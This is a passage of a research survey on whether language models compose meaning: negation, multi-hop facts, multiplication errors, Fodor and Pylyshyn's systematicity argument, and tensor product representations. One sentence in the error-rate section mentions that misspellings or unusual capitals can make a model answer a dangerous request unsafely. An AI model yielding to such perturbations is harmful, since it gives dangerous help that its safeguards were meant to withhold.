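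Moraitaki and colleagues link the correction's uneven effect to how each language expresses negation. They class negation in Russian and Arabic as more complex than in English, Spanish, Greek and Tagalog. But Russian, like Greek, usually negates a verb with a separate word. The correction also uses a parsing method suited to English and a threshold set on English data, so its failures may come from the parser rather than from how well the model handles the language. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers checked only 30 items per language.

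### Models that write answers about images

Models that generate text about a picture share CLIP's failure only in part. Alhamoud and colleagues gave three sets of their multiple-choice questions to LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP image network to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA did far better than the CLIP models, although its image network came from one of them. The image vectors must therefore contain enough information to answer many of the questions. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that Vicuna helps because it learned from text with plenty of negation, whereas CLIP learned from captions.

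LLaVA can't simply replace CLIP in a search engine, because it has to process each picture together with the query. CLIP can store a vector for every picture in advance and quickly compare them all with the query.

These models also have trouble with "not". *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) describes failures on negated multiple-choice questions about images, and Yoon and colleagues' models often repeated their original answers when questions about pictures were negated. Qwen3-VL avoids this difficulty when it judges search results, because it is asked whether the cashier is present, and the right answer is "no".

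## Chained facts and multi-step problems

In mathematics, composing two functions means feeding the output of one into the other. If f takes a novel to its author and g takes a person to their birthplace, then g(f(x)) takes a novel to its author's birthplace:

f(*Frankenstein*) = Mary Shelley

g(Mary Shelley) = London

g(f(*Frankenstein*)) = London

The phrase "the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*" has the same structure, because its meaning depends on who "the author of *Frankenstein*" refers to. This kind of composition is in some ways easier to study than negation. It has a definite intermediate result, and researchers can check separately whether a model knows each of the two facts, or "hops".

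### Knowing both facts but missing the combination

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge that each required two facts. The models often missed the combined question although they answered both parts correctly on their own. Press and colleagues called the rate of these failures the compositionality gap. If a model correctly answers who wrote each of 50 novels and where each writer was born, but gives the right birthplace for only 30 when the two questions are combined, its gap is 20/50, or 40%.

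Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the gap in newer models. Their 18 tasks included facts (find a film's director, then the director's year of birth), arithmetic (add 100, then double) and words (find the opposite, then translate it into Spanish). The table gives averages over four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model (%) | Gap in the second model (%) |
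|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49 | 18 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before they answered.

The test probably exaggerates the gap. Each prompt gave ten worked pairs and a new input but no instruction, so a model had to infer from pairs like "Heartbreak Hotel" and "1935" that the task was to give the singer's year of birth. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it. They also accepted only one answer per question, so a model that correctly gave "authentic" as the opposite of "bogus" and "auténtico" as the Spanish for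 "authentic" would still fail the combined question if it answered with the synonym "genuino".

But the gap also appears with ordinary questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion weights on 20 chains of facts. The models knew nearly every individual fact, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

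Models can also fail to chain facts when the prompt states all of them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave transformers the birth years of three people and said that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The prompt then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion weights scored about 50%, and all the smaller models scored within five percentage points of guessing. The same models were at least 99% accurate when a similar short prompt stated the requested year directly.

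Allen-Zhu's models had only ordinary pretraining, without any later training on instructions or reasoning. The strongest systems of late 2026 can chain several facts without writing out the intermediate steps, so the gap isn't a fixed limit of transformers. But it does show that a model can learn f and g separately without learning to compute g(f(x)).

### When models skip the intermediate answer

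A model may answer a multi-step question correctly without combining the facts it depends on. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly because it had learned to associate her name with the United States. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text.

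Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer, f(x), inside the network. They used the "logit lens", which turns the vector after each layer into scores for words, much as Zhou and colleagues did with negated prompts. At each layer, f(x) gets a mark of 1 divided by its rank among the words, so tenth place gets 1/10. Its highest mark across the layers measures how clearly the intermediate answer appeared.

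When Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly before the translation. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, there was no detectable trace of the director. Most individual cases were just as clear-cut, with 82% of the scores either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Accuracy was only slightly higher on tasks where the intermediate answer showed up, so going straight to the final answer often worked.

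Which route the model took depended on how its embeddings were arranged. Let e(x) be the model's input vector for x and u(y) the vector it uses to score y as an output. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift b that would lead from every input to its answer:

u(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + b.

They fitted b to 100 examples and tested it on the rest. Across tasks, the better the shift worked, the less often the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. Plausibly, a model composes two steps when training hasn't given it an easy way to get the answer directly.

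This evidence has some weak points. Only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include, and three of those differed only in the language of the translation. A different method of decoding the vectors lowered r² to 0.30. A single shift can work well just because the answers resemble one another, as years do. A model might also represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

The intermediate answers that did appear contributed at least partly to the final answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activity from a prompt asking for one word's opposite in German into a prompt asking for another word's opposite in Spanish. This made the model more likely to give the first word's opposite in Spanish, so the copied activity must have carried the opposite in a form the model could translate into either language. The effects were smaller in the other tasks they tried.

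### Why the second fact is harder to use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. After long training, the network answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in two-step training questions. It later improved on questions where only the second fact had appeared in them. Accuracy stayed near chance when the network had seen the second fact only on its own.

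Their explanation is that the network learns to look up a fact only in its lower layers. When it learns that Mary Shelley was born in London, for example, the lower layers learn to find "London", and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In the question about *Frankenstein*, the lower layers find "Mary Shelley", and the upper layers then have to look up her birthplace, which they never learned to do. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict the final layer's vector from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but did much worse on two-step questions.

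They then changed the architecture so that the network ran the same four layers twice. The second run could use whatever the layers had learned about single facts, and the network generalised to every kind of two-step question. So the original network had stored both facts, but the second was in layers that had already run by the time it was needed.

Pretrained models show a similar pattern when researchers teach them new facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, yet fail to give "the birthday of X's friend" for people who weren't in its two-step training examples. As with the noun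 phrases in COGS, a network has to be trained on a part in the position where it will later use it.

### Small elephants and red cars

An adjective also works like a function, taking the meaning of a noun and returning the meaning of a phrase. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, because "small" means small for an elephant. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares models' answers about such phrases with what their internal vectors contain, using 12 models from four families, each with 2 to 14 billion weights.

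One test used inferences like those about cars and elephants. Another tested whether models can judge if a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply "The thief was arrested". The third tested whether models classify a trenchcoat as a coat and a turncoat as something else.

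The models' answers were erratic. On the alleged-thief test, instruction tuning lowered the F1 score of Llama 2 7B from 78.0 to 18.0. On the elephant test, every model scored between 33.3 and 42.7. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors did better than chance on both tests across the layers, and usually did best in the middle ones. Model size and instruction tuning made little difference to the classifiers' scores. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably represent compositional information but don't reliably use it in their answers.

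Many of the models seem not to have been doing the task. Five of the 12 scored exactly 33.33 on the elephant test, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if the two answers were equally common. Three models from different families all scored 78.49 on the other test, which a constant answer would also produce if it were correct for about 85% of the sentences. The models with high scores may therefore have done no better at the task than those with low scores.

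The classifiers are also weaker evidence of composition than they seem, because they were trained on the correct answers. They could have learned which adjectives behave like "small" or "alleged" even if the vectors don't contain the meaning of the whole phrase. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish whether a model uses the information. But the study adds to the evidence from negated prompts that a model can contain relevant information and still answer wrongly.

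### Multiplication and compounding errors

Many problems require far more than two steps. To multiply 7 by 49, a pupil works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which gives 343. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew such procedures as graphs, with arrows from each number to the numbers computed from it. They applied the same analysis to logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and to the problem of choosing numbers with the largest possible sum from a list when no two can be adjacent in the list.

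ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for one run, didn't help.

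They argue that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen in training instead of learning the procedure. The calculations behind correct answers had occurred more often in the training data than those behind wrong ones, but that could also happen if simple calculations are both more common and easier. The models' written working is stronger evidence. For four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from that training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the working, so the models must have reached many of those answers some other way.

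Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that long chains are bound to fail. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, c the chance that a step turns a wrong intermediate result back into a right one, and sₙ the chance of being right after n steps. Then

sₙ = (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁).

If errors are never repaired, c is zero and sₙ is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right then finishes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

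If c is above zero, the chance of being right settles at c/(c + ε) instead. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. With c at 0.1% and ε at 1%, a very long chain ends correctly 9% of the time. If the model checks its work and repairs a fifth of any remaining errors at each step, c rises to 20%, and with the same ε the chain ends correctly 95% of the time.

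The conclusion therefore depends on the model being unable to detect its mistakes. The formula isn't specific to transformers, since a person doing long multiplication without checking would face the same decline. The decline is a real danger for models that write one answer from start to finish, as most did in 2023, but the argument sets no limit on systems that go back and correct themselves.

### What writing down the steps changes

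When a model writes "The author of *Frankenstein* is Mary Shelley", the intermediate answer becomes part of its input. The lower layers can then look up where Mary Shelley was born as a single fact. This avoids the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues found, without any change to the network. It also explains an example in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, in which a model may identify the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" step by step but miss the answer when it has to reply at once.

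Writing also gives the model more steps of computation. One pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is, but each written token adds another pass that can build on earlier results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that for problems in which each step needs the result of the one before, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. According to the same analysis, filler tokens don't remove this limit, because the model doesn't choose them and so can't use them to record a result.

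Filler can still help with easier problems. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 51.0% to 61.7% on one task when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before its answer. The extra positions presumably let the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already 98.5% accurate on a multiplication task without writing any steps, and reached 100% with filler.

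Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as GPT-3's failures on larger multiplications show. The model still has to choose the right steps, carry them out correctly and detect any mistakes.

### A proof of 111 pages

AI systems can now chain steps together over very long arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The best method known in 2024 needed about n^2.37, and many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2.

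Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the argument that no method can beat 9/4. Such a method could be used to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such method exists. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The other half of the result, that 9/4 is achievable, comes from a paper OpenAI released in early October. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of that half, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explained it later the same month.

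A system that made uncorrected errors in 1% of its steps would have almost no chance of producing such a proof. The result is new, so the system can't have copied the whole argument from its training data, although it may have reused familiar pieces, as human mathematicians do. The collapse that Dziri and colleagues observed was therefore not a permanent limit on what transformers can compose across written steps. A finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts, so it's harder to tell how much of the reliability comes from the model and how much from checking and repeated attempts.

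The proof is much weaker evidence about composition within a single pass. A system that writes down every intermediate result may never need to apply g to an f(x) that exists only in its internal vectors. GPT-5.5's multiplication is more direct evidence that one pass can carry out a chain of operations. But accuracy alone can't show whether the model computes the intermediate numbers or takes a shortcut, as Llama 3 seems to do when it goes from a film to its director's year of birth.

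## Whether approximate composition counts as composition

Researchers don't share a standard for deciding whether a shortcut that gives the right answer counts as composition. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) called it an open question whether networks can learn and behave compositionally, and noted that answering it first requires settling what compositional behaviour is. The main positions go back to an older dispute about the human mind.

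### The phrase-book argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), compare knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. From the book, someone could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they argue from it as follows:

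1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".
2. If sentences had no parts, this would be a mystery. If the same rule builds both sentences from the same noun phrases and verb, it is what we would expect.
3. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so thoughts come in the same pairs.
4. The two thoughts must therefore consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
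5. In a neural network, one node can excite another but can't contain it as a part. So the mind, at the level of thought, is not a neural network.

The last step depends on comparing two toy machines. A "classical" machine, which works like an ordinary computer, writes "A & B" on a tape, and the symbol "A" is part of what it has written. A single rule (from "P & Q", write "P") then covers every such expression, however long. The other machine, a network, has a node labelled "A & B" that excites a node labelled "A". The labels only help the reader, and the network would run the same way with different ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore require that a classical system's representations have parts, and that the arrangement of those parts cause what the system does.

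Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a classical system. But a network without that structure might learn to understand "John loves the girl" without learning to understand "the girl loves John", so it wouldn't explain why we don't find people who understand only one of the two. On this view, an adequate architecture has to guarantee systematicity rather than merely allow it.

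Some of the networks trained on SCAN look like phrase-book learners, since they could follow "jump" and "walk twice" but not "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn also cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage when they allow different kinds of noun phrase in subjects than in objects, a distinction that small transformers trained on COGS do make.

Even symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. In step 2, it follows because the grammar has one category of noun phrase for both subjects and objects. A programmer could write a classical grammar with separate categories for the two, and it would handle one sentence of a pair but not the other. So the guarantee has to come from something else, such as the way a learner forms its categories. Training can affect this in neural networks too. Moisio and colleagues got a transformer to treat subjects and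 objects much more alike just by varying its training data.

*Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) disputes the last step instead. It argues that structure couldn't be the real point of disagreement, because researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and says it is generally unclear whether any of them explained systematicity without merely implementing a classical machine.

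### Putting structure into numbers

One of those answers was the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s. It preserves word order, which is lost when word vectors are added together. Each part of a sentence gets a vector called the filler, and each position gets one called the role. The tensor product (⊗) binds the two by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, and the sum of the results represents the sentence.

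Let John be (2, 1) and the girl (1, 3), and leave out the verb. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Simply adding the two words gives (3, 4), whoever loves whom. Binding them to roles first gives a small table of numbers for each sentence:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| The girl ⊗ object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum: "John loves the girl" | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
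| Sum: "the girl loves John" | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The sums differ, and the parts can be recovered from them. Adding the two numbers in each row and halving gives the subject. For "John loves the girl", this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John. Subtracting the second number from the first and halving gives (1, 3), which is the girl. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

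This only loosely meets the condition that representations have parts. "A" has its own place on the classical machine's tape, but no number in the sum 3, 1, 4, −2 belongs to John alone. A defender of the classical view can object that although we can calculate John from the vector, John is not a part of it that could cause anything. The natural way to test this objection is to change only John's contribution and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

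### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran tests of this kind on ordinary networks, which have no tensor product in their design. (Smolensky is one of the four authors.) They chose a set of roles and fitted this formula to a network's own vectors:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

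The f's are fillers and the r's are roles. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result of combining them, so the structure needn't be visible in the vector's individual numbers. The formula's output then replaced the network's own vector as input to the rest of the network. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information required to produce them.

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With roles that recorded each letter's position from both ends, the formula gave the right output at least 97% of the time on average for every design and task. The networks encoded order when the task required it. Giving all the letters the same role, which amounts to a bag of words, worked badly for these tasks but well for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

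The larger test used GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks, including arithmetic, running short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the input at every layer, and average accuracy never fell more than 2.4 points below the original model's. They then edited single parts. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model answered as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite in 98% of such edits. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

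These edits nearly meet the demand that structure cause behaviour, and they answer much of the objection about John. The researchers also tested whether the networks were storing each pairing of word and position as a separate item. They fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as C in third place, and then tried it on lists that contained them. When a list had three unfamiliar pairings, putting the leftover letters in the empty places at random would succeed one time in six. The formula did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

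One reason for caution is that the researchers chose the roles, and for GPT-OSS they wrote a separate parsing procedure for each task to assign them. They don't claim that networks compute a tensor product, and several related binding schemes would fit the same formula. A simple program could do every task perfectly. Each edit turned one ordinary input into another, so the edits show that the model keeps words and positions separate, but they don't show that it can handle combinations unlike its training data.

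It is also unclear how far the structure is grammatical. In seven language models, information about a whole sentence collects in the vector at the full stop after it. Roles based on word position fitted these vectors much better than roles based on grammar. In language tasks with GPT-OSS, however, edits that followed the sentence's structure worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. Perhaps a model keeps a record of the words in order and works out the grammar when a task requires it.

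McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks come close to being symbol systems but aren't quite, a position Smolensky calls limitivism. An edit that works nine times in ten suggests a structure that matters but isn't exact. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vector at the full stop. The decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's versions. The formula may be removing noise from the model's vectors. Part of the gain may also arise because the formula starts from the actual words and their positions, so it can restore details that the model's vectors have lost.

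### Enough composition from training

Psychologists inferred that people think in symbols because people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn rules from a few examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that this behaviour no longer proves that a system uses symbols, because networks without built-in symbols now do these things too. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated, for instance, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

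They credit scale and practice at combining things rather than architecture alone, since new designs trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise. The 2023 meta-learning experiment provided such practice, and Russin and colleagues suggest in *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) that ordinary pretraining on text works as a kind of meta-learning too.

In this account, symbols still help describe the problem. Griffiths and colleagues borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. One kind of explanation says what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like, and another says what processes the system uses. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how they do it. Logic and grammar would likewise describe the problems that thought solves and their ideal solutions, and something like a neural network would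 carry out the processes.

This account's weak point is the training data. Language models learn from sentences, computer code and mathematics, all produced by people who could already compose. Griffiths and colleagues say that this training seems critical. They also cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large models use trillions, and models trained on human amounts are much less impressive. So the account shows how a learner can pick up systematicity from systematic data, but not yet that people acquire it that way.

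Sceptics such as Dziri and colleagues doubt that the networks learned much systematicity, and think that they assemble answers from remembered fragments. But reusing familiar pieces is compatible with composing, and people do both. The test of composition is whether the same operation also works on a piece that has never been in that position. Stored fragments alone can hardly explain Moisio and colleagues' results with noun phrases in new positions. GPT-3, however, failed on larger multiplications, which it probably would not have done if it had learned a general procedure.

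### What a survey asked researchers

In 2024, McCurdy and colleagues surveyed people working in the field about this disagreement. Their survey, *Toward Compositional Behavior*, starts from a working definition of compositional behavior: when people think of an input as made of parts, a model that gives correct outputs for those parts, alone or in other combinations, will also give a correct output for the whole. Respondents first judged whether this definition was satisfactory, then responded to 11 further statements.

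Three of the statements concern whether current methods are good enough, taking in turn tests of behaviour, analysis of representations and analysis of processing. Another three concern what else an evaluation needs: parts inside the model that people can interpret, evidence that the model uses those parts as expected, or a link between the parts and the outside world. The remaining five set out what is left to do:

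- Current models compose well enough, and further research isn't a priority.
- Larger models and datasets will probably solve the problem.
- Changes outside the model, such as better training data or prompts, will probably be enough.
- The model's own design or way of learning has to change.
- The design has to include explicit symbolic computation.

Respondents broadly accepted the definition, agreed that the models of the time didn't meet it, and doubted that scale alone would be enough. They disagreed about what to do instead. Models have improved greatly since then, so the respondents' assessment of them is out of date, but the disagreement about what counts as evidence is still current.

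The definition concerns only behaviour. A large enough lookup table would satisfy it, and so would a model that got every part wrong, because the definition requires nothing of such a model. It also allows no exceptions. The compositionality gap that Press and colleagues measured is in effect the rate at which a model violates the definition on two-step questions.

### Parts that are present but unused

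On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a lookup table doesn't compose, however good its answers, because no internal structure produces them. Moisio and colleagues likewise call compositional representations necessary for compositional behaviour. The survey treats whether interpretable parts are necessary as a matter of opinion. That seems right, since the lookup table example shows that the answer depends on what we mean by composing.

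Such parts aren't sufficient, though, because later layers still have to combine them and use the result. Language models given negated prompts often failed at that stage. GPT-OSS is another example. The tensor formula closely reproduced its performance on syllogisms, which was only 76%. A system can represent "No polite agents are painters" with every word in its proper role and still draw the wrong conclusion.

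McCoy and colleagues describe another way a network could have vectors that look compositional without being able to handle new combinations. An older program, word2vec, learned one fixed vector per word, and the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Those vectors look compositional, but word2vec is only a table of vectors that training adjusts one by one. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. Similarly, a network might have well-structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data. McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of the failures on COGS, but they haven't tested it.

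### How many mistakes are too many

People don't always meet the survey's definition either. In the 2023 experiment with an invented grammar, they failed to meet it on about a fifth of the instructions. Griffiths and colleagues add that people, like language models, let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is valid. They conclude that a network with similar faults may describe human thinking better than a flawless symbol system would.

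Fodor and Pylyshyn answered an early version of this point. Few people can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and critics took that as evidence against grammar rules that can apply without limit. But people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, and they easily follow a long chain like "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". This suggests that they have the rule but run out of memory.

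So the error rate alone is a poor standard, and what the errors depend on also matters. Griffiths and colleagues think some network failures on long inputs may also come from limited memory, and the gains from writing out steps fit that idea. But limited memory can't explain why the translation network failed on "I am not daxy", which is only four words long. Nor does it explain why a misspelling or unusual capital letters can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, a weakness Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. Errors on short, easy inputs count most against a claim that a network has learned a rule.

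### What would count against each view

The classical view is hard to refute with a network, because Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that any network with the right internal structure implements a classical system. Refuting them would require a network that is reliably systematic but whose behaviour doesn't depend on such structure. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-OSS's behaviour does depend on it, at least approximately. Evidence that people often understand one sentence of a pair but not the other would also damage the argument, because it would contradict the first step.

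It would count against the tensor product account if networks did well on a structured task but no reasonable set of roles fitted their vectors, or if editing the roles left their answers unchanged. This could have happened, since several sets of roles did fail in these experiments. The exception in arithmetic therefore deserves a closer look. But a researcher who can keep trying new roles can always attribute a failure to the wrong choice of roles.

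Griffiths and colleagues call for networks trained on the kind and amount of experience that children have. If such networks kept failing at combinations that children manage easily, even with varied data, that would count against the idea that training is enough. So would finding that people stop making errors when given time and paper, while the networks keep making errors on the same problems.

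The sceptical view predicts failure whenever the fragments are unfamiliar, so success on combinations known to be absent from the training data counts against it. Researchers can ensure that absence for small networks, but the largest models' training data is undisclosed, so a sceptic can always suppose that it contained something similar. Tasks built on rules invented after training make that explanation less plausible, especially if the model has to answer without writing down any steps.
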